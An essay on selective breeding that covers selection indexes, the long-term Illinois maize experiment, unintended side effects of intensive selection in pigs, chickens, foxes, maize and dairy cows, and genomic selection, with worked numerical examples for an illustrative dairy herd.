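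A breeder who looked only at the chosen cows' own intervals would also underestimate the problem. Suppose the records for milk and interval have a correlation of 0.1, lower than the genetic correlation because luck affects the two traits separately. The chosen cows' intervals are then 4.2 days longer than average. Multiplying this by the interval's heritability of 0.04 suggests a change of only 0.17 days in the next generation, about an eighth of the true figure. The calculation leaves out the fact that the cows were chosen for milk. A breeder who knows the genetic correlation can predict the cows' inherited intervals better from that fact than from the intervals themselves.

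### The selection index

A farmer who wants more milk without longer calving intervals has to select on both. *The Efficiency of Three Methods of Selection* (Hazel and Lush, 1943) compared three ways to select for several traits: improving one trait at a time, setting a minimum standard for each trait, and adding the traits into a total score. Hazel and Lush found the total score the most efficient and one trait at a time the least. A breeder who uses minimum standards discards an outstanding milker that just misses the mark on another trait, while with a total score her milk yield can make up for the weakness.

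A selection index combines several measured traits into a weighted sum, which breeders use as a single criterion for selection. Smith (1936) developed one for plants. Wheat breeders, for example, judged plants in the field by features such as ear size, without knowing how well each feature predicted a plant's hereditary worth. Smith calculated the weights using a statistical method of Fisher's. Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959), in *Restricted Selection Indices*, remark that his argument involved essentially no genetic theory, because it applied to plant varieties that reproduce themselves unchanged.

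In *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes*, Hazel (1943) worked out how to weight traits when choosing parents so that their offspring would be better. His method needs each trait's economic value, standard deviation and heritability, along with the phenotypic correlations (those between the recorded values) and genetic correlations between each pair of traits. It does not require identifying any genes. Hazel could build an index even though he described many fundamental problems as "still incompletely solved", including how common dominance and epistasis were and how often one gene affected several traits.

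In the invented herd, the index is the milk record minus some number k times the interval record. To hold the interval still, k must make the chosen parents' breeding values for the interval equal to the herd's average. The relevant quantity is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together in their own units. The covariance between milk records and breeding values for the interval is the genetic correlation times the two standard deviations of breeding values, or 0.3 × 548 × 6 = 986. The covariance between interval records and the same breeding values is 6² = 36. The two effects cancel when k = 986/36, which gives

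index = milk − 27.4 × interval.

With the phenotypic correlation of 0.1, this index has a standard deviation of about 1,229 kg. Its covariance with breeding values for milk is 273,000, compared with 300,000 for milk records alone. The milk gain is therefore 1.4 × 273,000/1,229, or about 311 kg a generation instead of 420, and the expected change in the interval is zero. Most of the loss comes from the larger standard deviation, because the interval record is mostly luck, and subtracting 27.4 times that luck makes the index a poorer guide to the milk a cow can pass on.

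Preventing 1.4 days of lengthening means giving up 109 kg of milk a generation, or about 79 kg for each day, and the farmer can decide whether that is worthwhile. Preventing only part of the lengthening loses less milk for each day avoided. A weight of 10 instead of 27.4 would give up about 20 kg of milk and prevent more than a third of the lengthening. Hazel's own method chooses the weights that bring the greatest economic return, and does not require any trait to stay unchanged. Where nobody can put a definite economic value on a trait, Braskamp (1980), in *Selection Index for Desired Gains*, suggests using the changes expected from different indexes to help decide between them.

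The farmer can therefore work out the size of a side effect and prevent it without knowing its mechanism, but only by measuring it. Someone has to record the calving intervals of many related cows to estimate the genetic correlation, and keep recording them to use the index. Otherwise, milk yield still rises by 420 kg a generation, but the milk records don't show that the cows are slowly becoming harder to get in calf. Real dairy herds later developed this problem.

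Selecting on more traits at once weakens the selection on each. A breeder who keeps one animal in ten and selects equally on eight unrelated traits can select on each trait only about as strictly as a breeder who keeps three animals in four based on that trait alone. Breeders therefore have to leave most traits out, and they usually include the ones they already think are important.

### The Illinois maize experiment

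The University of Illinois began a long selection experiment in 1896, four years before botanists rediscovered Mendel's work. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) traces its first hundred or so generations. C. G. Hopkins started with one variety of maize, Burr's White, and selected separate strains for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. Each year, he and his successors analysed individual ears from every strain and sowed seed from roughly the best fifth. They analysed 120 ears per strain in most of the early generations and 60 after the 28th, and never brought in maize from outside.

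*Illinois chemical strains*, a note by the experimenters, gives the starting values. A later note with the same title, by Leng and Woodworth, reports results for the 50th generation. The rounded figures for 100 generations come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. Exact values vary with the season and the field.

| Strain and measured content | 1896 | 50th generation, 1949 | After 100 generations |
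|---|---|---|---|
| High oil: oil | 4.70% | 15.36% | 20% |
| Low oil: oil | 4.70% | 1.01% | 1% |
| High protein: protein | 10.92% | 19.45% | 32% |
| Low protein: protein | 10.92% | 4.91% | 4% |

By the 61st generation, the difference between the two oil strains was 34 times the standard deviation of the original maize. All four strains had gone beyond anything found in unselected maize. Hopkins could not have obtained this result merely by keeping the best plants of 1896, because none of them came close to it. Selection had brought together versions of genes that had been scattered among many plants.

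Later work supports Fisher's view that many genes each have a small effect. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that when researchers crossed the high-oil and low-oil strains, they found at least 50 places on the chromosomes that contributed to the difference in oil content, none of which accounted for more than 2% of it. The experimenters had produced this difference without knowing about any of those places.

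After 48 generations, the strains still had enough variation for further selection. In 1948 the experimenters took seed from each one and began selecting in the opposite direction. The first two rounds produced apparent progress in three of the four reversed strains and little in the one descended from the low-oil strain, but all four eventually responded. The original low strains made no further progress after the 76th generation. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to the difficulty of measuring still less oil in the low-oil strain and to the plant's physiology in the low-protein strain, since kernels need some protein to grow.

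Side effects are unusually well documented in this experiment because the researchers also measured protein in the oil strains and oil in the protein strains in each generation. In the high-oil strain, oil rose from 16.1% to 22.4% between generations 65 and 100, while starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. Starch also fell in the high-protein strain, from 32.7% to 23.4%. Some of this decline occurs because a kernel with more oil or protein has less room for starch. Dudley concludes that it will be difficult to raise either without losing starch. In crosses between the high-protein and low-protein strains, the correlations between starch and protein ranged from -0.82 to -0.96, so a selection index that held starch constant would give up much of the gain in protein. The correlations between starch and oil in crosses between the oil strains were weaker, from -0.21 to -0.75, so a similar index could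 keep more of the gain in oil.

The protein strains show why one correlation may not be enough to predict a side effect. Over the first 70 generations, oil fell from 4.7% to 3.1% in the low-protein strain but did not change in the high-protein strain. If the same fixed correlation had applied to both strains, selecting for high protein should have raised oil about as readily as selecting for low protein lowered it.

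### Why long forecasts failed

At three points in the Illinois experiment, researchers forecast what the four strains would do next. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, checked these 12 forecasts and found that only two or three had come true. After ten generations, one researcher expected all four strains to level off soon, but three kept changing. After 50 generations, others expected protein content in the high-protein strain to stop rising, but it rose by more than three percentage points over the next ten years.

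Those forecasts extended past trends, so Leng also tried the breeder's equation. For each strain, he used the heritability from the previous ten generations to predict the response over the next ten, then compared the prediction with the actual response. His predictions for the first ten generations used results from the first two or three. Of 24 predictions, 14 were clearly too high, five clearly too low and five about right. According to some of the predictions for low oil, the strain would have run out of oil within another 10 to 20 generations.

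This is a severe test, since the equation strictly predicts only the next generation. It was more accurate when researchers used it that way. In the 65th generation, they bred families of related plants to estimate the genetic variance directly. The gain they predicted for one round of selection was close to the average gain per generation up to then. Lush had made the same distinction in 1951. According to Lohmann Information, he thought breeders could forecast the near future quite well, but could not estimate how far a trait could eventually go without knowing which genes were present, how common they were and what they did.

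One reason for the failures is that selection changes the figures in the equation. Chosen parents vary less than the whole population, so their offspring start with less genetic variation. Variation also shrinks as helpful versions of genes become very common. In both Illinois oil strains, the heritability calculated from the actual response fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. The low-oil strain had almost stopped responding by then, but the high-oil strain still gained about three quarters as much per generation as at the start. This was partly because its ears differed more in oil content than before, so the experimenters could choose parents further above the average. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, adds that the simple equation relies on a bell-shaped distribution of breeding values, which selection distorts.

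Genetic correlations can change too. If a breeder selects for two traits at once, gene versions that improve both soon become common throughout the herd and stop contributing to differences between animals. The versions that improve one trait at the other's expense remain, so the two traits increasingly conflict. Lin (1978) lists such changes among the limitations of selection indexes, along with errors in the original estimates. Suppose the true genetic correlation in the invented herd is 0.5, but the farmer estimates it at 0.3. An index with a weight of 27.4 would then let the interval grow by about 0.75 days a generation, while the farmer believed it was not changing.

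When the genetic correlation is very strong, even perfect estimates do not help much. At a correlation of 0.9, a farmer who held the interval constant would raise milk yield by only about 31 kg a generation. *Visualizing Genetic Constraints* (Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues, 2013) describes the extreme case, in which a population has no inherited variation in some combination of traits. Selection for that combination achieves nothing, even if each trait varies a good deal by itself.

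Heritability also depends on the population and its conditions. If a farmer starts feeding all the cows alike, the differences due to feeding disappear and heritability rises, although no gene has changed. In the Illinois high-protein strain, the experimenters began adding nitrogen fertiliser in the 53rd generation. The gain per generation then rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points, and heritability, calculated from the response to selection, rose from 0.07 to 0.12. Dudley suggests that the extra nitrogen let genes for higher protein show their effects, so that selection could act on them. This may partly explain why the forecast of no further gain, made after the 50th generation, was so wrong. Some estimates have changed little, however, and researchers still find a heritability of about 0.10 for litter size in pigs, as they did decades ago.

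Leng made better long-range forecasts of oil content by analyzing the size of the germ and its percentage of oil separately. The germ is the part of the kernel that grows into a new plant, and it holds most of the oil. Between the 6th and 40th generations, the high-oil strain changed mainly by growing a larger germ, from 14% to 21.5% of the kernel. In the low-oil strain, the germ hardly shrank, but its oil content fell from 30% to 15%. The experimenters had selected only on total oil and had not chosen either change.

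Leng projected these two parts forward from the 40th generation to the 60th. For high oil, he got 14.9% and the breeder's equation gave 17.2%; the actual figure was 14.8%. For low oil, he got 0.65% and the equation gave 1.20%; the actual figure was 0.77%. He needed to know only a little about how the kernel stores oil, and nothing about the genes involved. But he made these calculations after the 60th generation had grown, and for only two strains. He found no similar way to divide up protein content, and concluded that there was no suitable basis for predicting what the protein strains would do.

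## Unintended traits under intensive selection, from the 1950s

A breeder in the 1950s could calculate a correlated response in advance, but only for a trait that somebody had recorded. Breeders of chickens, pigs and dairy cows mostly recorded growth, fat, feed and milk, because farmers' incomes depended on them. In *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed more than a hundred studies of how the animals' health, fertility and behaviour had changed under this selection. They concluded that selection is "essentially a black box technique" when breeders don't understand the bodily processes it acts on.

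A genetic correlation measures how strongly two traits are linked, but not why, and what a breeder can do about the link depends on its cause. If two neighbouring genes on a chromosome are responsible, the reshuffling of genes in each generation will eventually separate them, and the breeder can keep the animals that have only the good one. If a single gene affects both traits, reshuffling can't separate the traits.

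### Lean pigs that died of stress

In the 1970s, farmers in many countries lost pigs that had seemed healthy but whose muscles stiffened and who overheated and died after being loaded onto lorries. OMIA's *Malignant hyperthermia in Sus scrofa (pig)*, an entry in a catalogue of inherited animal disorders, lists other triggers, including mating, hot weather and the anaesthetic halothane. Many susceptible pigs that survived until slaughter produced pale, soft meat that leaked water. The entry attributes the growth of the problem partly to strong selection for leanness.

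The cause is one altered letter in the gene for a calcium channel in muscle. Calcium makes muscles contract. In affected pigs, the channel releases too much of it under stress, so the muscle burns fuel uncontrollably and produces heat and acid. Leaking calcium may also explain why these pigs are lean, since muscles that keep contracting slightly would grow and use up fat. According to *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production*, the mutation reached commercial herds through boars of the heavily muscled Pietrain breed, which farmers used to reduce fat.

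A pig usually develops the syndrome only if it inherits the mutation from both parents. Virginia Cooperative Extension, an advisory service for farmers, reports that carriers, pigs with one copy, used feed more efficiently, had less fat and had larger loin muscles than pigs without the mutation. The carriers' meat was also over 8% paler and lost more moisture. A breeder who selected for leanness would therefore have favoured carriers, and when two carriers mate, a quarter of their piglets on average have two copies.

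*Effect of the Halothane Gene on Pre-Slaughter Mortality* (2023) used ear samples from all 107 pigs that died over two months on the way to two Spanish abattoirs or while waiting there. The researchers estimated that 0.02% of pigs without the mutation died in this way, compared with 0.09% of pigs with one copy (carriers) and 2.29% of pigs with two. At these rates, about 0.6% of the offspring of two carriers would die before slaughter.

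Before anyone had found the gene, breeders could have piglets breathe halothane through a mask and discard those whose muscles stiffened. This test generally missed carriers, which have only one copy of the mutation. Suppose the mutation makes up 10% of the copies of the gene in a herd. About 1 pig in 100 then has two copies of the mutation and 18 in 100 have one, so a breeder who discards every pig that fails the test removes only a tenth of the mutant copies. After ten generations the mutation would still make up 5% of the copies, even if carriers had no advantage in leanness.

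Researchers recognised pale, soft pork as a problem in 1953 and had traced it to abnormal calcium release by the 1980s, according to *Genome-wide detection and characterization of positive selection in Korean Native Black Pig*. In *Identification of a mutation in porcine ryanodine receptor associated with malignant hyperthermia*, Fujii, Otsu and Zorzato (1991) reported the same mutation in five lean, heavily muscled breeds, and evidence that all five had inherited it from a common source. A DNA test based on their discovery lets breeders identify carriers and remove every copy in one generation.

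American breeders used the test widely. *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* reports that at one time half the pigs arriving dead or dying at packing plants carried the mutation, but by 2006 only about 5% of dead and immobile pigs did. The figures show that the mutation had become rare, but not that deaths had fallen as much. Many pigs without it still react to halothane, and the researchers traced another stress syndrome to a different muscle gene. *Diversity across major and candidate genes in European local pig breeds* found that the original mutation still made up 21% of the copies of the gene in one local breed, the Krškopolje, probably because farmers had crossed the breed with German Landrace pigs.

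Knowing the gene also let breeders choose to keep it. Fujii and colleagues mention "controlled inclusion" as an alternative to elimination. For example, a farmer can mate boars that have two copies with sows that have none, so that every pig sent to slaughter has exactly one. These pigs are leaner, but they have paler meat and a slightly higher risk of death.

Two genes can produce the same visible trait but different side effects, so a breeder who judges by the trait alone cannot know which side effects to expect. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes "double muscling" in beef cattle, which results from the loss of a gene called myostatin and brings lower fertility, more difficult births and fewer surviving calves. In sheep, a different gene, callipyge, produces similarly heavy muscles. One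 study found none of these harms in the sheep, though their meat is tougher.

### Growth and milk at the body's expense

Dutch broilers, chickens raised for meat, weighed 1.25 kg at slaughter in 1965, at 59 days old. By 1996 they weighed 1.9 kg at 44 days. Rauw and colleagues cite an estimate that selection caused 85 to 90% of the increase in broilers' weight. Unlike the lean pigs' problems, the broilers' problems came from many genes and from the demands of growth itself.

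Researchers compared a commercial chicken strain from 1991 with an unselected strain dating from 1957. By 42 days of age, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the unselected birds. A cartilage defect at the top of the shin bone affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the unselected birds. The two strains came from different original populations, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

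After the third week, most deaths in the modern strain were from sudden collapse, leg problems or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Ascites had been a disease of high altitudes, where the air has less oxygen, but from about 1980 it also appeared in broilers at sea level. Rauw and colleagues report that selection for growth had made the heart and lungs smaller in proportion to the body. Faster growth requires more oxygen, so these birds could run short of it even at sea level.

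Selection had also changed their appetite. In one long experiment, researchers bred one line of chickens for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. They then damaged part of the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate eating, in hens from both lines. The low-weight hens became obese, as the researchers expected, but the high-weight hens did not, which suggests that this part of the brain was no longer limiting how much they ate. In another test, researchers could make day-old low-weight chicks take 150% more food than they ate by choice, while high-weight chicks were already eating as much as they could hold.

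Breeders selected chickens for weight, and a weakened sense of fullness was one trait that made them heavier. This may even be profitable in a bird slaughtered after six weeks. But the hens and cocks that produce the next generation live much longer, and the hens become less fertile if they grow too heavy. Farmers therefore have to restrict the food of these breeding birds, whose large appetites are a result of the selection for weight.

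Rauw and colleagues explain many such side effects with resource allocation theory, which starts from the fact that an animal cannot use the same energy twice. The components of reproductive success multiply. For instance, a sow's total number of piglets is her number of litters times their average size. Suppose she can divide ten units of energy between living longer, which allows more litters, and having larger litters, and that the number and size of her litters each rise in proportion to the energy she puts into them. An even division gives 5 × 5 = 25, while 8 and 2 give only 16. Natural selection therefore tends to favour intermediate values, and a breeder who selects hard for one trait moves the animal away from them.

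The theory also explains why a genetic correlation can differ between farms. If animals differ mainly in how much food they can take in and use, those that grow fastest may also be the healthiest. If they all take in and use about the same amount of food but differ in how they divide it between growth and other needs, the fast growers have less left for those other needs. High-yielding Western dairy cows often cannot maintain their yield, health and fertility together in the tropics, where they face heat, disease and poor feed.

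The ability to fight infection, which an animal needs only occasionally, may be one of the first to suffer. Fighting an infection takes a lot of energy. According to Rauw (2012), *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, fever raises an animal's energy use by 7 to 15% for each degree Celsius. When the bacterial disease erysipelas broke out in an experiment with turkeys, it killed 11.8% of those from a line selected for weight and 1.6% of unselected birds, a difference nobody would have noticed without the outbreak.

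The theory allows for both positive and negative correlations, so it predicts little unless someone measures the resources available to an animal. Rauw and colleagues call for that research and describe the results in pigs and cattle as more contradictory than those in chickens. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* cites studies of rabbits and dairy cows in which high production did no harm, and argues that breeders can obtain animals that sustain production, fertility and health together. The evidence suggests that trade-offs are common but not inevitable.

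Dairy cows show why the results are hard to interpret. In early lactation, a high-yielding cow usually puts more energy into milk than she gets from her feed, and she uses body fat to cover the difference. This shortage appears to delay the hormone pulses that lead to ovulation. In one study, cows first ovulated an average of ten days after the shortage peaked.

Three selection experiments compared the fertility of cows bred for milk with that of control cows. In one, on 625 Holsteins over 16 years, the trend in days open (the time from calving to the next pregnancy) did not differ significantly between the two groups. In another, on 1,056 Jerseys over 17 years, the selected cows took 110 days to become pregnant and the control cows took 99. But farm staff had waited 11 days longer before first inseminating the selected cows, which accounts for the whole difference. The third experiment had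 only ten cows in each group. After 20 years of selection, the high-yielding cows ovulated about as early as the control cows but first showed signs of heat 66 days after calving instead of 43. Staff who relied on those signs to time insemination would have missed the cows' early cycles.

### Hens that gained by harming others

The selection criterion can cause harm when animals live together. A hen in a shared cage may lay well partly because she keeps others from the feed or pecks them, sometimes to death. Suppose that in a cage of nine, one hen's behaviour lets her lay ten more eggs a year but makes each of the other eight lay two fewer. She has the best record in the cage, but the cage as a whole produces six fewer eggs. A breeder who selects on individual records will choose her, and the next generation will contain more hens like her. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare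 issues through breeding* distinguishes an animal's direct effect on its own performance from its associative effect on the performance of others. A hen's individual record does not include her associative effect on her cage mates.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment, begun in 1982, that changed the criterion for selection. Muir kept each cock's daughters together in one cage and selected or rejected the whole family based on the cage's overall performance. Because the hens were sisters, a family with an inherited tendency to peck suffered from its own pecking.

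Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen originally caged rose from 91 to 237. Most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer, but they also laid more often, as their daily laying rate rose from 52% to 68%. The largest improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the selected hens in shared cages died about as often as unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Muir inferred that farmers might no longer need to trim these birds' beaks to stop them injuring one another.

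Muir's control hens lived in single cages, so they cannot show how much mortality in shared cages would have fallen without selection, for example because of better care. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a quail experiment with a closer comparison. Researchers limited the birds' access to feed so that they had to compete, and selected two lines for weight. They selected the first line only on each bird's direct effect on its own weight, and the second also on its effect on its companions' weight. After 23 rounds of selection, the second line had gained weight, while the first had gained none and its mortality had risen. Selection had made the birds in the first line better competitors, and the harm they did to one another cancelled the potential gain in weight.

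Both remedies required only a score that included what each bird did to the others, so breeders didn't need to know which genes or brain processes make a bird aggressive. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports similar results in flour beetles, where selecting whole groups changed population size in both directions and selecting individuals did not.

### Belyaev's foxes

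Many domestic animals have white patches, drooping ears or curled tails. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected that early farmers had produced these traits as a side effect of choosing tame animals. In 1959 he began to test this in Siberia with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after his death, described its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

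The researchers selected the foxes for tameness alone. Every month, from when a pup was one month old until it was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers graded the foxes by how they responded to people. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit. In the sixth generation, the researchers added a new highest class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Typically no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females became parents. The researchers did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that differences in behaviour would mostly reflect heredity. By the tenth generation 18% of the pups were in the highest class, and by the late 1990s 70 to 80% were.

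Other traits had changed too. Trut reported a white patch on the head in 12.4% of the selected foxes, compared with 0.71% of farm foxes not selected for tameness. Curled tails occurred in 9.4% of the selected foxes and 0.83% of the unselected ones. The famous floppy ears remained very rare, at 0.23% compared with 0.17%. Selected pups began to show fear of unfamiliar things at about nine weeks instead of six, and after 12 generations the selected foxes had little more than half the blood level of stress hormones found in the unselected group. Belyaev thought selection for tameness had altered genes that control the timing of development, which then affected many parts of the body.

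In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) objected that the experiment had not started with wild animals. They traced its foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show foxes there that already had white patches and were friendly with people. Lord and colleagues also found too little evidence that the supposed domestic traits appear together in other species.

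Trut and two co-authors replied in 2020 that the Canadian foxes were far less friendly than the selected ones. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder argued in the same journal that Lord and colleagues had attacked an overly rigid version of the idea, since domestic species need not all share every trait.

The foxes' history refutes the popular account in which wild foxes turned into something like dogs within a few decades. It is less damaging to the claim of a correlated response, because selection always works on variation that is already present. If a few of the founders had white patches, selection for tameness could explain why the patches became seventeen times as common in the tame foxes as in other farm foxes. So could chance, since only a few males fathered each generation and a trait that some of them happened to have could spread. Trut considered inbreeding too low to explain the changes,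 but a single tame line can't show whether the same traits would appear again. Several lines, each selected separately for tameness, would have been a much better test. The evidence that selection for tameness caused the changes is stronger for fear and stress hormones, which are obviously connected with tameness, than for coats and tails.

### A weakness that appeared with a new fungus

In the 1950s and 1960s, American maize breeders wanted a cheaper way to produce hybrid seed, which comes from crossing two different lines. Because a maize plant can pollinate itself, seed companies hired large crews every summer to pull the tassels, which bear the pollen, off the intended mother plants. A type of maize discovered in Texas made this unnecessary because it produced no working pollen, and breeders saw no sign of a side effect.

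The male sterility came from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which maize inherits only from the mother. A breeder could therefore pollinate a Texas plant from any good line, repeat the cross with the offspring for several generations, and get plants with nearly all of that line's nuclear genes but the Texas cytoplasm. Genes from the father restored pollen production in the hybrids that farmers grew. By 1970, about 85% of American hybrid maize had this cytoplasm, including hybrids that differed widely in their other genes.

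That summer a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread north from the Gulf coast in warm, wet weather. Earlier strains had done only modest damage in the United States. The new one produced a toxin especially harmful to plants with Texas cytoplasm and destroyed roughly 15% of the national crop.

In the 1970s researchers grew Texas maize cells and kept those that survived the fungal toxin. The plants they raised from these cells produced pollen again. Researchers later found that one mitochondrial gene caused both the lack of pollen and the weakness. Its protein disrupts pollen development and otherwise does little harm, but when the toxin binds to it, it causes leaks in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The breeders could not have had the labour-saving trait without the weakness, much as pig breeders could not get leanness from the halothane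 gene without its risks.

The pigs were dying on ordinary lorries, whereas the weakness in maize appeared only under conditions that differed from those in which the crop had been bred. In fields without the new strain of the fungus, a breeder could have measured disease every year and found no correlation with the cytoplasm worth correcting. Researchers in the Philippines reported in 1961 that maize with Texas cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to the disease, but American breeders did not see the same weakness in their own fields and kept using the cytoplasm.

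Seed companies corrected the problem quickly once they knew the cause. They still had lines with ordinary cytoplasm and went back to removing tassels by hand. Seed was short in 1971, but by 1972 they could supply most farmers with resistant maize. The change was this fast because the older lines still existed and farmers buy new hybrid seed every year.

### How breeders corrected dairy fertility

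Dairy breeders could not return to older stock without losing decades of progress in milk yield, and they had no single gene to remove. Average yield in the Netherlands rose from 4,029 kg per lactation in 1950 to 7,220 kg in 1996. Rauw and colleagues cite a review that found little or no link between yield and fertility in data from before 1970. In data from after 1975, high-yielding cows more often had poorer fertility. The resource allocation theory would predict such a change as rising yields used up any reserves the cows had.

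Farm records made the problem look smaller than it was. Many data sets included only cows that had calved and left out those culled because they had not. Farmers also gave their best milkers more chances to conceive. A study of pigs on two farms shows how much such omissions can matter. It found no clear genetic link between fast, lean growth and the time sows took to breed again. When the researchers counted sows culled after weaning a normal litter as having failed to come into heat, the relationship became consistently unfavourable.

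Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch source of agricultural teaching material, dates general awareness of the dairy problem to around 2000, about 25 years after the link began to appear in the data. By then, three studies of cows in their first lactation had estimated the genetic correlation between milk yield and calving interval at 0.32, 0.55 and 0.66.

The remedy was to add fertility to the selection index. Norway, which kept national records of insemination and disease, had done this in the early 1970s, and its main dairy breed largely avoided the decline. The United States published its first national fertility evaluations in 2003 and gave fertility about 7% of the weight in its main index that year. The inherited fertility of American Holsteins, which had been falling since about 1960, levelled off in the 2000s and then began to rise. This roughly fits Rauw and colleagues' earlier estimate that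 a change in a breeding programme would take five to ten years to alter the genetic trend in commercial animals. The American correction took more than three decades from the first signs in the data, and most of that time passed before fertility entered the index. Breeders reversed the decline with better records and different weights, without first working out how a cow's body divides energy between milk and pregnancy.

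It is less clear how far the cows themselves have recovered. *Research in Reproduction*, published in 2017, found little improvement in dairy fertility over the previous decade and reported that about 60% of pregnancy attempts failed. Breeding values can improve for some years before conception rates do, because genetics is only one of many influences on conception and older cows remain in the herds. Pregnancy rates can also rise without any genetic improvement, because many farms now use hormone injections to schedule ovulation, so staff no longer have to detect heat.

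Other harms remain. In their 2021 review, van Marle-Köster and Visser describe lameness as a continuing problem in dairy cows and pigs, and mastitis, an udder infection, as an important one in cows. More than half of the sows that farmers have to cull after their first litter are culled for reproductive failure. Breeders could select against more of these problems, but they would need consistent examinations of feet, udders and gait on many farms, which cost far more than weighing milk. Progress would also be slow, because such traits tend to have low heritability.

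Adding a fertility measure can also have side effects. Pig breeders selected for larger litters, a measure that counts weak and healthy piglets equally. According to *Research in Reproduction*, this selection led to more illness before birth and more runts.

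## Genomic selection and known genes, from 2001

In the 1990s geneticists began searching for the individual genes behind milk yield, growth and other traits that breeders had until then handled only statistically. They used markers, places in the DNA where animals of one species commonly differ by a single letter. If cows with one letter at a marker give more milk than cows with the other, a gene that affects milk probably lies nearby on the same chromosome. *Genomic selection in livestock populations* reports that researchers occasionally found the causal mutation, but only when it explained an unusually large share of the genetic variance. Most traits depended on many genes, as Fisher had assumed in 1918. The extra gain from selecting on markers was nearly proportional to the share of the variance they explained, so knowing a few genes helped breeders only a little.

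Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, proposed using markers across all the chromosomes at once, without finding any of the genes. This method, genomic selection, let breeders predict an animal's genetic value much earlier, but they did not learn from it how any trait works.

### Predicting breeding values from markers

Genomic selection starts with a reference population, usually thousands of animals that have marker readings and performance records. For dairy bulls, the records are those of their daughters. A statistician uses these data to estimate an effect for each marker. If each copy of the letter G at some marker goes with 2 kg more milk than the letter A, a calf with two Gs scores 4 kg higher than a calf with two As. The breeder then reads the markers of newborn calves, adds up the effects for each one, and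 keeps the calves with the highest totals. As *Comparison of analyses of the QTLMAS XII common dataset* points out, the calves and their close relatives need no performance records of their own.

Estimating the effects is difficult because there are usually more markers than animals, so many sets of effects fit the records equally well. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard tried several methods on a simulated population with about 50,000 effects to estimate. They judged each method by its accuracy, the correlation between predicted and true genetic values in the recorded animals' offspring. Using only the largest effects gave an accuracy of just 0.32, because an effect that looks large in limited data is often partly due to chance. Keeping all the effects but shrinking them towards zero gave 0.73, even though this method assumed that every stretch of chromosome contributed equally to the variation,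 which was "far from true" in the simulation. Methods that let some stretches contribute more than others reached 0.85, even when they started from incorrect assumptions about how much the stretches differed.

A marker can predict a trait without causing it. Parents pass on DNA in long pieces, so a calf usually inherits a marker together with the genes next to it. If a marker predicts milk yield only because of a neighbouring gene, changing the marker's letter in an embryo would not change the yield. The same caution applies to tools that read a language model's internal features, since a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

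### Faster gains in dairy cattle

Dairy breeders used to wait for the records of a bull's daughters before using him widely. *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements* gives this wait as one reason genomic selection came to dairy cattle first. According to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, the first official American evaluations appeared in January 2009, and within a few years most matings used bulls that had only a genomic evaluation. Extension's *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection* reports that the fathers of new breeding bulls used to be about 7 years old on average when their sons were born and are now about 2.5. The mothers' average age fell from 4 to 2.5.

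The yearly gain depends on this age, which breeders call the generation interval, L:

yearly gain = i × accuracy × σA / L.

Here i is the selection intensity and σA is the standard deviation of breeding values, which is 548 kg of milk in the invented herd used earlier. Suppose that a bull's evaluation has an accuracy of 0.9 once his daughters have records, that a calf's genomic evaluation has an accuracy of 0.7, and that the selection intensity is 1.4 in both cases. Bulls chosen on their daughters' records then have an advantage of 1.4 × 0.9 × 548 / 7, or 99 kg for each year of the generation. Bulls chosen as calves have an advantage of 1.4 × 0.7 × 548 / 2.5, or 215 kg per year, which is more than twice as much even though their evaluations are less accurate. Offspring inherit half of the advantage in either case.

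The gains in real herds were smaller than this but still large. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that after France introduced genomic evaluations in 2009, yearly genetic gain rose by 50% in Montbéliarde, 71% in Normande and 33% in Holstein bulls. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, estimated increases of about 50 to 100% for milk and its components in American Holsteins. Both studies compare the years before and after the change and lack a comparison herd that kept the old method, but the shorter generations could account for gains of this size.

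The American improvement was greatest, at three- to fourfold, in traits with low heritability, such as fertility and lifespan. Records from 50 daughters give an accuracy of about 0.90 for a bull's estimated breeding value when the trait's heritability is 0.30, but only 0.58 when it is 0.04, as for calving interval in the invented herd. A reference population helps because it pools the records of many bulls' daughters. Breeders had already added fertility to the selection index, and genomic selection made that decision take effect sooner.

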